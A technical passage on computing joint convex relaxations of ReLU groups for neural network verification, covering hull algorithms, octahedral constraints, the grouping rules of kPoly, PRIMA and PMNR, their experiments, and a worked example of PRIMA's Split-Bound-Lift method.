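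Chazelle's algorithm is optimal for the worst input, but he says it is not output-sensitive, meaning that its running time does not shrink in proportion when the hull is small. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and output would be preferable. Fukuda reports that such algorithms exist when no more than d of the points lie on a common hyperplane, but that none was known for the general case.

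ReLU groups usually belong to the general case because every corner lies on y_i = 0 or y_i = x_i, so many corners share these two hyperplanes. In the box with k = 2, six of the nine corners lie on y1 = 0, but Fukuda's condition allows only four.

### The double description method

The classical algorithm for converting between descriptions is the double description method of Motzkin and colleagues. It keeps the inequalities and the corners of a polytope side by side, which, according to *New Implementations of the Double Description Method*, is where the name comes from. It adds one inequality at a time:

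1. Sort the current corners into those that satisfy the new inequality and those that violate it.
2. Find every edge that joins a satisfying corner to a violating one, and add a new corner where the edge crosses the new hyperplane.
3. Delete the violating corners.

This finds corners from inequalities, whereas computing a convex hull requires finding inequalities from points. The two problems are equivalent by duality. If the origin is in the interior of the hull, each facet is given by an inequality of the form a1x1 + a2x2 ≤ 1 (in two dimensions). The inequality holds on the whole hull exactly when it holds at each of the given points, so each point (v1, v2) imposes the linear condition a1v1 + a2v2 ≤ 1 on the coefficients. The pairs (a1, a2) that satisfy all these conditions form a polytope called the dual, and each of its corners gives the coefficients of one facet of the hull.

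Suppose the hull is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The inequality a1x1 + a2x2 ≤ 1 holds at all four corners exactly when |a1| + |a2| ≤ 1, so the dual has the corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which stand for x1 ≤ 1, −x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1. Adding the point (2, 0) to the hull adds the condition 2a1 ≤ 1 to the dual, which only (1, 0) violates. The edges from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, −1) cross the line a1 = 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). The method replaces (1, 0) with these two points, so the facet x1 ≤ 1 is replaced by two facets, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 − x2 ≤ 2.

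A three-dimensional example shows how the number of corners can swell along the way. Let the polytope be

x1, x2, x3 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, x3 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5.

The first three inequalities leave one corner at the origin and three unbounded edges, and the method stores both. Adding x1 ≤ 1 gives a second corner, (1, 0, 0). Adding x2 ≤ 1 gives four corners and x3 ≤ 1 gives the eight corners of the cube, so each step doubles the number. The last inequality deletes the four corners with at least two ones. Six edges run from a surviving corner such as (1, 0, 0) to a deleted one such as (1, 1, 0), and each yields a new corner such as (1, 0.5, 0). With the four surviving corners, the result has ten.

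In three dimensions, building the cube first does no harm. In d dimensions, with the same inequalities for each coordinate and the same limit of 1.5 on the sum, the method builds all 2^d corners of the cube and ends with d² + 1 corners. For d = 20, it stores 1,048,576 corners to find 401. If it adds the inequality on the sum before the upper bounds, it starts with 21 corners, gains 19 with each bound, and never stores more than the final 401.

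The order of the inequalities therefore matters a lot, and the method can't determine a good order in advance. For some families of polytopes, every order is bad. Avis, Bremner and Seidel concluded that each main class of hull algorithms handles shared hyperplanes badly or fails to control the size of its intermediate results. They call polytopes that expose the second fault "dwarfed". Chazelle's algorithm also adds one inequality at a time in the dual space, but it computes an order that behaves like a random one, which keeps the intermediate work within the optimal bound.

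Müller and colleagues describe the growth in the double description method as exponential in the number of constraints, because each step can create quadratically many new vertices. This holds if the method keeps every candidate. If it discards candidates that are not true vertices, the upper bound theorem limits the intermediate polytope after r inequalities to the order of r^⌊d/2⌋ vertices, where d is the dimension. This bound is polynomial for a small group of ReLUs, but for a whole layer of n ReLUs the exponent is n.

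### Is there a shortcut for whole layers?

All these counts are upper limits, and some layers stay far below them. Let the inputs of n ReLUs fill the region |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 2, the diamond extended to n dimensions. It has 2^n sign regions and 2^n inequalities, but only 2n corners. The ReLUs add a single point to these, the origin with all outputs zero. The joint hull therefore has 2n + 1 corners in 2n dimensions, which makes it a simplex, with 2n + 1 facets. They are y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ x_i for each ReLU and one joint constraint for the whole layer:

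2(y1 + … + yn) − (x1 + … + xn) ≤ 2.

For 100 ReLUs, this exact hull has 201 inequalities, fewer than the 300 of the separate triangles. So one might hope for an algorithm that finds a short description of the hull, or another usable form of it, for every layer.

There is almost certainly no efficient way to optimize over the exact hull, and the identity 2·max(0, x) − x = |x| from the previous section shows why. Any graph can be turned into a network with one input v_i between −1 and 1 for each node and one ReLU for each edge, whose input is the difference v_i − v_j of the edge's two nodes. If x is a ReLU's input and y its output, adding up 2y − x over all the ReLUs gives the sum of |v_i − v_j| over all the edges. This sum is convex in the inputs, so it is largest at some point where every v_i is −1 or 1. There it equals twice the number of edges between nodes at −1 and nodes at 1.

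The sum of 2y − x over the ReLUs is linear, so maximising it over the layer's exact hull means splitting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. If the graph has three nodes, all connected to each other, at most two edges can cross between the groups, so the maximum over the joint hull is 4. The separate triangle relaxations allow 2 for each ReLU, so their maximum is 6.

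Any method that could optimise over the exact hull of every layer in polynomial time would also solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so the obstacle is not just a weakness of present hull algorithms. The argument does not apply to a group of fixed size k, because k edges allow only a bounded number of cases.

### What happens on typical groups

The exact hulls of small groups also tend to have far fewer constraints than the worst case allows. For k = 3, the input regions in k-ReLU and PRIMA have 26 inequalities, so by the upper bound theorem they have at most 48 corners. A six-dimensional polytope with 48 corners can have up to 15,136 facets, and splitting the input region by the signs of the inputs adds further points. Müller and colleagues computed the exact hulls of about 360 such groups while verifying one MNIST image on a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. They found 156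 constraints per group on average, about one hundredth of that limit, though this is only one image on one small network.

Fukuda likewise notes that, for hulls in general, inputs that produce the largest output hardly occur in practice. For points drawn at random from a sphere, the expected number of facets grows only in proportion to the number of points, but the number of facets per point rises steeply with the dimension. Once there are many points, it is about 6.8 in four dimensions, 187 in six, 10,262 in eight and 872,190 in ten. The corners of a ReLU group are much more regular than random points and give fewer facets, as the average of 156 shows, so for ReLU groups these figures indicate only that the number of facets per corner rises with the dimension, not by how much.

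In practice, exact hulls are usable for groups of up to about k = 3 ReLUs. For k = 4, exact computation takes several minutes per group, according to Müller and colleagues. Singh and colleagues compute exact hulls only for pairs and triples. For larger k, they relax every subset of l < k ReLUs in the group, computing C(k, l) hulls of 2^l pieces each. This takes less computation than one hull of 2^k pieces, but it misses any constraint that can be derived only by considering more than l of the ReLUs together.

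Computing the hulls takes time, and their constraints then enlarge the LP. The 360 groups for that image, with 156 constraints each, add about 56,000 inequalities, while the triangle relaxations of the same network need at most 1,500. The verifier solves this LP nine times, once per competing class, and must solve many more LPs if it also uses them to tighten the neurons' bounds.

Most of the 56,000 inequalities don't affect the answer. An LP has an optimal solution at a corner, and fixing a corner takes as many equalities as there are variables, fewer than 2,000 for this network. But we don't know which inequalities matter before solving the LP. The simplex method, for example, moves from corner to corner and must compute at every step which inequality it will reach next, so additional inequalities slow each step and often add more steps. When Müller and colleagues replaced the exact constraints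 with approximate ones, 44 per group on average, the final LP ran eight times faster.

The LP could in principle describe the hull by its corners instead of by inequalities. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the corners, and Fukuda writes this condition as an LP with one variable for each corner's weight. This would add a modest number of variables for a group of three ReLUs, but 3^100 for a layer of 100 ReLUs over a box.

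## Which neurons are grouped, and what is kept about their inputs?

Exact or nearly exact joint hulls are practical to compute only for groups of about three to five ReLUs, and they are tighter than separate relaxations only because they use relations between the inputs. A verifier must therefore choose which ReLUs to group and which relations between their inputs to keep.

### Octahedral constraints

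Take a group with inputs x1, …, xk, and let S be the relaxation of everything up to this layer. Ideally the verifier would project S onto these k inputs. Because the exact projection takes too much computation, kPoly and PRIMA work with a fixed list of expressions,

a1x1 + a2x2 + … + akxk, where every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1,

and find an upper bound for each one. The resulting inequalities are the octahedral constraints. There are three choices for each coefficient, and the expression with only zeros is useless, which leaves 3^k − 1 constraints: 8 for a pair, 26 for a triple, 80 for four ReLUs and 242 for five.

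An upper bound on −x1 is a lower bound on x1, so lower bounds need no separate treatment. Of the 26 constraints for a triple, six are the interval bounds l and u that the triangle relaxation also uses, twelve bound the sum or difference of two inputs, and eight involve all three. If those eight have the same right-hand side c, they describe the octahedron |x1| + |x2| + |x3| ≤ c.

Every constraint holds on all of S, so replacing the projection with the region P_J that these constraints describe is sound, though it can reduce precision.

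DeepPoly computes the right-hand side of each constraint by back-substitution, treating the expression as one more neuron. In the diamond example, this gives exactly the diamond's four inequalities, which already imply the four interval bounds.

Deeper in a network the bounds are usually looser. Give the second layer of the same network the inputs x7 = y1 + 2y2 − 2 and x8 = y2 − 1. DeepPoly finds the intervals −2 to 3 and −1 to 1, so both ReLUs are unstable, and the intervals alone allow x7 − x8 to reach 4. Back-substitution on the difference gives

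x7 − x8 = y1 + y2 − 1 ≤ 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 = p + 1 ≤ 2.

The true maximum is 1, because y1 + y2 never exceeds 2. Bounding the difference directly removes two thirds of the error. The remaining third comes from the first layer, where DeepPoly uses the triangles' upper inequalities but not the joint constraint on y1 and y2.

An LP that includes the first layer's joint constraint would find the exact bound of 1. But each triple would then need 26 LPs, and a layer can have hundreds of triples. On fully connected networks, kPoly and PRIMA compromise and solve LPs only for the interval bounds of single neurons, which shrinks the triangles that DeepPoly uses. Müller and colleagues write that the quality of the input region mostly determines how tight a group's relaxation is, so an imprecise region loosens both the relaxation and the bounds computed from it.

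### Relations that the octahedral constraints miss

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 gave the most precise results. Müller and colleagues call the resulting shapes a good trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Neither paper gives figures for other coefficients. Adding expressions to the list can't enlarge the region, so the larger lists Singh and colleagues tried presumably gave no further improvement.

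More coefficients can help, even in a simple case. Suppose a single number t between −1 and 1 feeds two ReLUs with inputs x1 = t and x2 = 2t. The possible inputs form a line segment, which has zero area. The octahedral constraints include x1 − x2 = −t ≤ 1 and x2 − x1 = t ≤ 1. Together with the intervals, they leave a parallelogram with corners (−1, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 0), which has half the area of the box given by the intervals alone.

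In this network, 2y1 − y2 is always 0, but the triangles only bound it between −1 and 1. The joint relaxation over the parallelogram raises the lower bound to −1/2 and leaves the upper bound at 1. The upper bound cannot improve because the parallelogram contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), which the network can produce at t = 0, and their outputs average to y1 = 1/2 and y2 = 0, which gives 2y1 − y2 = 1.

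Adding the constraints 2x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x2 − 2x1 ≤ 0 would reduce the parallelogram to the segment and make the result exact. But allowing all integer coefficients from −2 to 2 would lengthen the list for a triple from 26 expressions to 98, even after removing those that are multiples of others. Dividing each input by the width of its interval before forming the sums would also make the result exact in this example, with no extra constraints, but neither method does this.

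### How k-ReLU forms its groups

k-ReLU sorts the unstable ReLUs of a layer by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, and cuts the sorted list into disjoint blocks of k. The ReLUs with the largest areas, where the triangle relaxation is loosest, end up together.

This rule groups ReLUs by imprecision but ignores whether their inputs are related. Suppose four ReLUs have the inputs 4p, 3q, 2p and q, where p and q vary independently between −1 and 1. The triangle areas are 8, 4.5, 2 and 0.5, so sorting by area pairs 4p with 3q, and 2p with q. In both pairs, the inputs can take any combination of values in their ranges, so the joint relaxations are no tighter than the triangles. Pairing 4p with 2p and 3q with q would have let each joint relaxation use the relation between its inputs.

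Singh and colleagues compared sorting by area with choosing blocks at random on the first 100 test regions of ConvSmall, a small convolutional MNIST network. Sorting verified 35 regions, random blocks 34, and the triangle relaxation alone 20. Random blocks also gave worse bounds than sorting. A difference of one region in 100, on one network, is too small to show that sorting is better at verifying images. On this network, random blocks achieved nearly all of the gain in verified regions over the triangle relaxation.

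Singh and colleagues handled blocks of more than three ReLUs by relaxing every triple in the block. A block of five contains ten overlapping triples, and every pair of its ReLUs appears in three of them. No triple contains ReLUs from different blocks. Splitting 100 unstable ReLUs into blocks of five gives 20 blocks and 200 triples, which cover 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs, compared with 99 for disjoint triples.

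Singh and colleagues set k separately for each network:

- For the fully connected MNIST networks, they used k = 3 on the smallest, which has five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and k = 2 on the three larger ones.
- For the two large convolutional networks, called ConvBig, they used the triangle relaxation in the first three ReLU layers and blocks of five after that.
- For the two ConvSmall networks and a residual network with more than 100,000 neurons, they used the triangle relaxation in the first ReLU layer. In the remaining layers they chose k so that the total number of 3-ReLU computations stayed at or below 500.

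The limit of 500 translates directly into a block size. With m unstable ReLUs there are m/k blocks, each with C(k, 3) triples, so the number of triples is

(m/k) · C(k, 3) = m(k − 1)(k − 2)/6.

With 100 unstable ReLUs, blocks of seven use up the budget. With 250, blocks of five do, and with 1,000, only disjoint triples fit. The more unstable ReLUs there are, the fewer relations kPoly can use for each one.

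### PRIMA's overlapping groups

Like kPoly, PRIMA sorts the neurons of a layer by the size of their single-neuron relaxations. It then cuts the list into sets of n_s neurons (the partition size), which are larger than kPoly's disjoint blocks. Inside each set it chooses groups of k neurons such that any two groups share at most s neurons (the overlap). kPoly's blocks of five correspond to n_s = 5, k = 3 and s = 2.

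The overlap s limits the number of groups. If two groups share at most s neurons, no collection of s + 1 neurons can lie in both. The set contains C(n_s, s + 1) such collections and each group uses up C(k, s + 1) of them, so the number of groups is at most

C(n_s, s + 1)/C(k, s + 1).

With n_s = 100, k = 3 and s = 1, each pair of neurons can appear in at most one triple. There are 4,950 pairs and each triple uses three of them, so there can be at most 1,650 triples. Taking every triple would give 161,700 groups, 98 times that limit.

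The value 1,650 is slightly too high. A neuron has 99 possible partners and each of its triples uses two, so it can be in at most 49 triples. This limits the total to 100 · 49/3, or 1,633. A selection of this size covers nearly every pair once but leaves out most relations that involve three inputs at once. Setting s = 2 would allow every triple and cover each pair 98 times.

Choosing s = 1 also saves work on the input constraints. Two triples then never share a pair, so the 20 constraints of a triple that contain two or three inputs are not repeated in any other triple. At the limit of 1,650 triples, this requires 33,000 back-substitutions plus 200 for the intervals, while DeepPoly alone needs only those 200. For convolutional networks, Müller and colleagues use GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors.

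The actual numbers are often much smaller because PRIMA groups only unstable ReLUs. A layer with 21 unstable ReLUs allows at most 70 triples, so 21 in each of the MNIST network's five layers would give up to 350, close to the roughly 360 counted earlier for one image.

Müller and colleagues used k = 3 unless stated otherwise, with n_s = 100 for most ReLU networks. They lowered n_s to 50 for the residual network and the two fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer. For sigmoid and tanh networks, which have no stable neurons to leave out, they used n_s = 10. A smaller n_s reduces the number of groups in wide layers. If all 200 neurons of a layer were unstable, a single set of 200 would allow up to 6,633 triples, while four sets of 50 would allow 1,632.

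### What small groups cannot prove

PRIMA relies on the idea that many small, overlapping groups can capture most of the dependencies within a layer. A simple family of input regions shows how far this can go. Let the inputs of n ReLUs satisfy

|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn| ≤ r,

and write t_i = 2y_i − x_i. As in the diamond example, t_i = |x_i| for the true outputs, so a joint relaxation of the whole layer proves that the t_i add up to at most r.

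The joint constraint for a group J of k ReLUs can only use the relation between the group's own inputs, which is that the sum of |x_i| over J is at most r. The resulting constraint is that the sum of t_i over J is at most r. With disjoint groups there are n/k such constraints, and adding them bounds the sum of t_i over all n ReLUs by nr/k.

Using every possible group doesn't improve this bound. There are C(n, k) groups and each neuron is in C(n − 1, k − 1) of them, so adding all the constraints bounds C(n − 1, k − 1) times the sum by C(n, k) · r, and dividing gives nr/k again. No other combination of the constraints gives a better bound, because the point where every x_i is 0 and every y_i is r/(2k) satisfies all of them. Within one group, that point is the average of the 2k real cases in which one input is r or −r and the others are 0.

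With 100 ReLUs, the triangle relaxations bound the sum by 100r. Triples lower the bound to 33.3r, groups of five lower it to 20r, and only a group of all 100 lowers it to r.

Overlap starts to matter once the next layer gives the neurons different weights. Take four ReLUs, groups of two, and the expression 4t1 + 3t2 + 2t3 + t4, whose true maximum is 4r. The bounds depend on the pairs that the verifier uses:

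| Pairs | Bound on 4t1 + 3t2 + 2t3 + t4 |
|---|---|
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 7r |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 6r |
| all six pairs | 5r |

If only the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} are constrained, t1 and t3 can both equal r. Constraining every pair allows at most one of the four values to exceed r/2, and in the worst case all four equal r/2.

If the weights were 1, 0, 1 and 0, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give 2r, while using all six pairs would give the exact answer, r. The disjoint pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} would also give r. But each neuron in the next layer has its own weights, and no single division into disjoint pairs suits all of them.

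Small groups cannot capture some relations between inputs. Suppose 100 inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and their absolute values sum to at most 10. Three absolute values add up to at most 3, so any three inputs can take all values in their cube, and grouping them gains nothing over the triangle relaxations. The triangles bound the sum of the t_i by 100, while the true maximum is 10. Even groups of ten would not help, because a group needs at least eleven ReLUs before the limit on the sum rules out any combination of its inputs.

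How often trained networks produce such regions is a separate question, and the experiments below address it only indirectly.

### Testing the partition size, group size and overlap

Müller and colleagues varied n_s, k and s on the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, using the first 100 MNIST test images with ε = 0.026. The network classifies 99 of these correctly, and attacks find counterexamples for nine of those, so at most 90 regions can be verified. The table gives the runs in which they neither refined the neurons' bounds nor encoded any ReLUs exactly. The fourth column gives the limit derived above for a layer whose 100 ReLUs are all unstable.

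| n_s | k | s | Most groups per layer | Verified regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 1 | – | – | 21 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 150 | 26 | 5.75 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 315 | 28 | 6.52 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 5,700 | 28 | 67.79 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 155 | 28 | 54.05 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 1,650 | 28 | 16.59 |

The first few hundred triples produce the whole gain of seven verified regions. Letting triples share two neurons, or using groups of four, multiplies the runtime by at least eight and verifies no additional regions. Groups of four are slow even though there are fewer of them, because each has 80 input constraints instead of 26 and produces a larger hull. These results support Müller and colleagues' preference for many small groups over fewer large ones.

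In these runs, n_s = 20 verified as many regions as n_s = 100 in less than half the time, so the reason n_s = 100 became the usual setting is not clear from them. Müller and colleagues used n_s = 100 in every run that combined joint constraints with refined bounds, so those runs do not show whether the larger sets help in that case. The number of verified regions is also a coarse measure, because a bound can improve on every image without crossing zero on any. With 100 images, a difference of one or two regions means little.

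In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues measured how much the joint constraints raise the lower bound on the difference between two class scores, compared with the triangle relaxation. They used a ConvSmall network and the first 100 CIFAR10 test images. When they kept only a random tenth of PRIMA's groups (n_s = 100, k = 3, s = 1), 37% of the improvement from the full set remained.

Müller and colleagues also replaced PRIMA's groups with the same number of triples drawn at random. The random triples gave about 10 percentage points less improvement with the full number of groups and 3.4 points less with a tenth as many. It took about twice as many random triples to match PRIMA's selection. They explain that random draws put some neurons into several groups that overlap heavily and may leave other neurons out, and that this happens less when there are few groups. Other random seeds gave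 consistent results.

They conclude that PRIMA is fairly insensitive to the exact groups as long as there are enough of them. This result and Singh and colleagues' experiment with random blocks suggest that the number of groups matters more than the rule for choosing them. Neither experiment tested a rule that groups neurons with related inputs, though, so it is unknown whether a better rule would help.

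### Constraining only a few selected neurons

Unlike PRIMA, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds joint constraints for only a few neurons. Its method, PMNR, picks two or three neurons from one layer and keeps the single-neuron relaxation for all the others. Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a verifier that splits activation functions into cases and tightens the neurons' bounds between splits.

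The selection rule adapts a heuristic for choosing which neuron to split next. Both tasks look for neurons whose relaxation hurts the final result most. For each unstable neuron the rule does the following:

1. It considers each linear case of the neuron and derives linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output that are valid in that case, as functions of one input to the activation.
2. It combines the bounds over all cases and inserts the input's numeric range.
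3. It takes the average width of the resulting range as the neuron's score.

PMNR then selects the layer with the largest total score and the d highest-scoring neurons in it. A neuron with a large triangle scores low if it hardly affects the output, whereas sorting by area would rank it high.

For the selected neurons, PMNR adds constraints of the form

ε1(y1 − w1x1) + … + εd(yd − wdxd) ≤ b,

where each ε_i is −1, 0 or 1 and at least two of them are nonzero. The slopes w_i come from the single-neuron upper or lower bounds. There are 3^d − 2d − 1 choices of the ε_i, which is 4 for a pair, 20 for a triple and 72 for four neurons, and using both kinds of slopes doubles the number.

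The diamond's joint constraint, 2y1 + 2y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2, has this form. Dividing it by 2 gives (y1 − x1/2) + (y2 − x2/2) ≤ 1, where 1/2 is the upper slope of each triangle and ε1 = ε2 = 1.

PMNR fixes the left side of each constraint and searches for the smallest sound b by optimising over the relaxed network, without computing a convex hull or octahedral constraints. It then repeats the search for every combination of the selected neurons' cases and keeps the loosest of those bounds if it is tighter than the first one. With three ReLUs, each of the 20 constraints needs nine optimisations for one kind of slope. The procedure, including the selection, runs up to ten times and stops early if the bounds no longer improve.

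Shmuel and Katz tested it on 344 robustness queries for six fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. They used the new constraints only for the initial bounds and used DeepPoly to tighten the bounds after each split. The table gives the number of queries that Marabou decided with each of five ways of computing the initial bounds.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | LP tightening, no joint constraints | PMNR, random neurons | PMNR, selected neurons | PMNR-All |
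|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign, max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU, sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 273 | 301 | 94 |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. For the network with sign and max activations, the paper's text gives 27 queries for the selected neurons, but only the 18 in its table fits the total of 301.)

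PMNR decided 99 more queries than DeepPoly, and 65 of them came from one network, which has eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs. The LP tightening without joint constraints was no better than DeepPoly, which suggests that the joint constraints produced the gain. Shmuel and Katz also report that PMNR's average runtime was 17% shorter than DeepPoly's, but each method's average covers only the queries it decided, so the two averages are over different sets of queries.

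Randomly chosen neurons were enough for 71 of the 99 additional queries. On four of the six networks, random and selected neurons decided equally many. The selection rule helped on the other two, and on the network with bilinear and softmax activations it raised the number from 10 to 29. When there are only a few groups, a poor choice can also do harm. On the network with sign and max activations, Marabou decided half as many queries with random neurons as with plain DeepPoly. Running the procedure once instead of up to ten times lost only three queries and cut the average time from 619 to 451 seconds.

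PMNR-All adds constraints for all groups of d consecutive unstable neurons in every layer. It decided every query for the network with bilinear and softmax activations, seven more than PMNR, so the additional constraints helped there. On the other networks it was mostly too slow to finish. This is weak evidence against PRIMA's use of many groups, because PMNR-All runs several optimisations for each constraint, whereas PRIMA builds all the constraints of a small group within milliseconds. Shmuel and Katz leave a direct comparison with PRIMA and k-ReLU to future work, and none of their six networks uses only ReLUs.

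## How does PRIMA build the constraints for one group?

For each group, PRIMA starts from octahedral constraints on the k inputs and must produce inequalities on 2k variables, the inputs and outputs together. According to Roth, kPoly uses the cdd library to list the corners of all 2^k sign regions with the outputs attached, then to convert these corners directly into inequalities in 2k dimensions. Müller and colleagues replace this conversion with the Split-Bound-Lift Method (SBLM), which adds the outputs one at a time and computes several smaller hulls along the way.

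### The steps

Let P be the group's input polytope.

1. Split P at x1 = 0 into a part with x1 ≥ 0 and a part with x1 ≤ 0. Split both parts at x2 = 0, and continue up to xk. This gives a tree with P at the root and 2^k leaves, and in each leaf every ReLU of the group is linear.
2. Take two leaves that differ only in the sign of xk. Add the coordinate yk to both, and set yk = xk where xk ≥ 0 and yk = 0 where xk ≤ 0.
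3. Compute the convex hull of the two results and put it in the place of their parent in the tree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one level higher with the next output, until only the root is left.

The root then contains all k inputs and k outputs, and PRIMA adds its inequalities to the LP. Müller and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 lifting. They choose the order of the variables at random. They compute the hulls with their approximate algorithm, the Partial Double Description Method (PDDM), but every hull in the example below is exact.

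### Splitting the cut-off diamond

The paper's example is the variant of the diamond with its top cut off:

|x1| + |x2| ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 1.2.

Splitting at x1 = 0 and then at x2 = 0 gives four leaves.

| Leaf | Inequalities besides the two signs | Corners (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | −x1 − x2 ≥ −2, x2 ≤ 1.2 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0.8, 1.2), (0, 1.2) |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −x1 + x2 ≥ −2 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) |
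| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ −2, x2 ≤ 1.2 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0, 1.2) |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ −2 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) |

Each leaf has exactly one of the diamond's four edges. The method must then combine these edges into a single inequality that also contains the outputs.

### Adding y2

Take the two leaves with x1 ≤ 0. In the upper one y2 = x2, and in the lower one y2 = 0. Both are still flat pieces, but they now lie in the three-dimensional space of x1, x2 and y2, where they meet along the line x2 = 0 like two pages of an open book. Their hull, which the paper calls K2, has the five corners

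(−2, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2, 1.2), (0, 1.2, 1.2) and (0, 0, 0),

written as (x1, x2, y2), and five inequalities:

- x1 + x2 − 2y2 ≥ −2
- 0.375x2 − y2 ≥ −0.75
- y2 ≥ x2
- y2 ≥ 0
- x1 ≤ 0

An inequality holds on the hull of two pieces exactly when it holds on both pieces, so these five are easy to check. On the upper piece y2 = x2, so the first inequality becomes x1 − x2 ≥ −2. On the lower piece y2 = 0, so it becomes x1 + x2 ≥ −2. These inequalities define the two left edges of the diamond. The first inequality covers both edges because the term −2y2 changes the coefficient of x2 from 1 to −1 when x2 is positive.

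The second inequality is the upper side of a triangle. The input x2 lies between l = −2 and u = 1.2, so the triangle relaxation gives

y2 ≤ 1.2(x2 + 2)/3.2 = 0.375x2 + 0.75.

On the upper piece this inequality reduces to −0.625x2 ≥ −0.75, or x2 ≤ 1.2. On the lower piece it reduces to 0.375x2 ≥ −0.75, or x2 ≥ −2. The lower piece has no side at x2 = −2, only the corner (0, −2). Matching the sides of one piece with the sides of the other does not find all of the hull's inequalities, because some touch a piece only at a corner, and PRIMA needs the hull algorithm to find those.

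The list no longer includes x2 ≤ 1.2 because that inequality follows from x2 ≤ y2 and y2 ≤ 0.375x2 + 0.75. Together these give 0.625x2 ≤ 0.75, so x2 ≤ 1.2.

### Adding y1

The two leaves with x1 ≥ 0 give the mirror image, K1. It has the same inequalities, except that x1 ≥ 0 replaces x1 ≤ 0, and the one from the diamond's edges reads

−x1 + x2 − 2y2 ≥ −2.

The last step adds y1, with y1 = x1 on K1 and y1 = 0 on K2, and takes the hull of the two results in four dimensions. Müller and colleagues obtain six inequalities:

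- x1 + x2 − 2y1 − 2y2 ≥ −2
- 0.375x2 − y2 ≥ −0.75
- y1 ≥ x1
- y2 ≥ x2
- y1 ≥ 0
- y2 ≥ 0

The first constraint in this list is the joint one, which arises in the same way as before. Setting y1 = 0 turns it into the inequality of K2, and setting y1 = x1 turns it into the inequality of K1, because x1 − 2x1 = −x1. Two rounds of merging have therefore combined all four edges of the diamond into one inequality. The triangle inequality for y2 does not contain x1 and holds on both K1 and K2, so this step leaves it unchanged.

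These six inequalities describe the exact convex hull. Solving for the points where four of them hold with equality gives seven corners, written as (x1, x2, y1, y2):

In this example with two ReLUs, yᵢ = max(xᵢ, 0), the seven points (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) are (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0), (0, 1.2, 0, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2, 0, 1.2).

In each of them, y1 and y2 are the correct ReLU outputs for x1 and x2, so no sound convex relaxation can be smaller.

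### Which outputs remain possible

At x1 = x2 = 0 the correct outputs are y1 = y2 = 0. The two triangles independently allow y1 up to 1 and y2 up to 0.75, so the allowed outputs form a rectangle of area 0.75. The joint constraint adds y1 + y2 ≤ 1, which cuts a corner off the rectangle. The remaining region has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.25, 0.75) and (0, 0.75) and an area of about 0.47. The largest possible sum of the outputs falls from 1.75 to 1.

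The joint constraint can also tighten a single output once both inputs are known. Since y1 is at least x1 and at least 0, the constraint implies

2y2 ≤ 2 + x2 − |x1|.

At x1 = x2 = 1 this gives y2 ≤ 1, which is exact, while the triangle relaxation allows y2 up to 1.125. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0 it forces y2 to be 0, while the triangle relaxation allows up to 0.75. Müller and colleagues show this effect in a plot of the allowed values of x1, x2 and y2.

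### Why all the splits come first

It might seem simpler to handle the ReLUs strictly one after the other, splitting only at x1 = 0, adding y1 and taking the hull before touching x2. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, do this with the same cut-off diamond. Their first step gives

y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1, 2y1 ≤ 2 + x1 + x2, 2y1 ≤ 2 + x1 − x2 and x2 ≤ 1.2,

and this polytope is the input of the step for y2. On this diamond the shortcut costs nothing, provided that both hulls are exact. The final result is the same six inequalities.

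On other regions it does lose precision. In Mao and colleagues' toy network, x1 = x2 = t for a number t between −1 and 1, so the two outputs are always equal. The hull after adding y1 is the triangle with corners (−1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), written as (x1, x2, y1). It contains (0, 0, 0.5), the midpoint of the first and last corners. Splitting at x2 = 0 keeps this point and assigns it y2 = 0, so the final relaxation allows y1 = 0.5 with y2 = 0. With SBLM, the midpoint never appears at this stage, because those two corners lie in different halves of the tree. Each half is a segment on which y1 = y2, so the equality also holds on their hull, which is a triangle.

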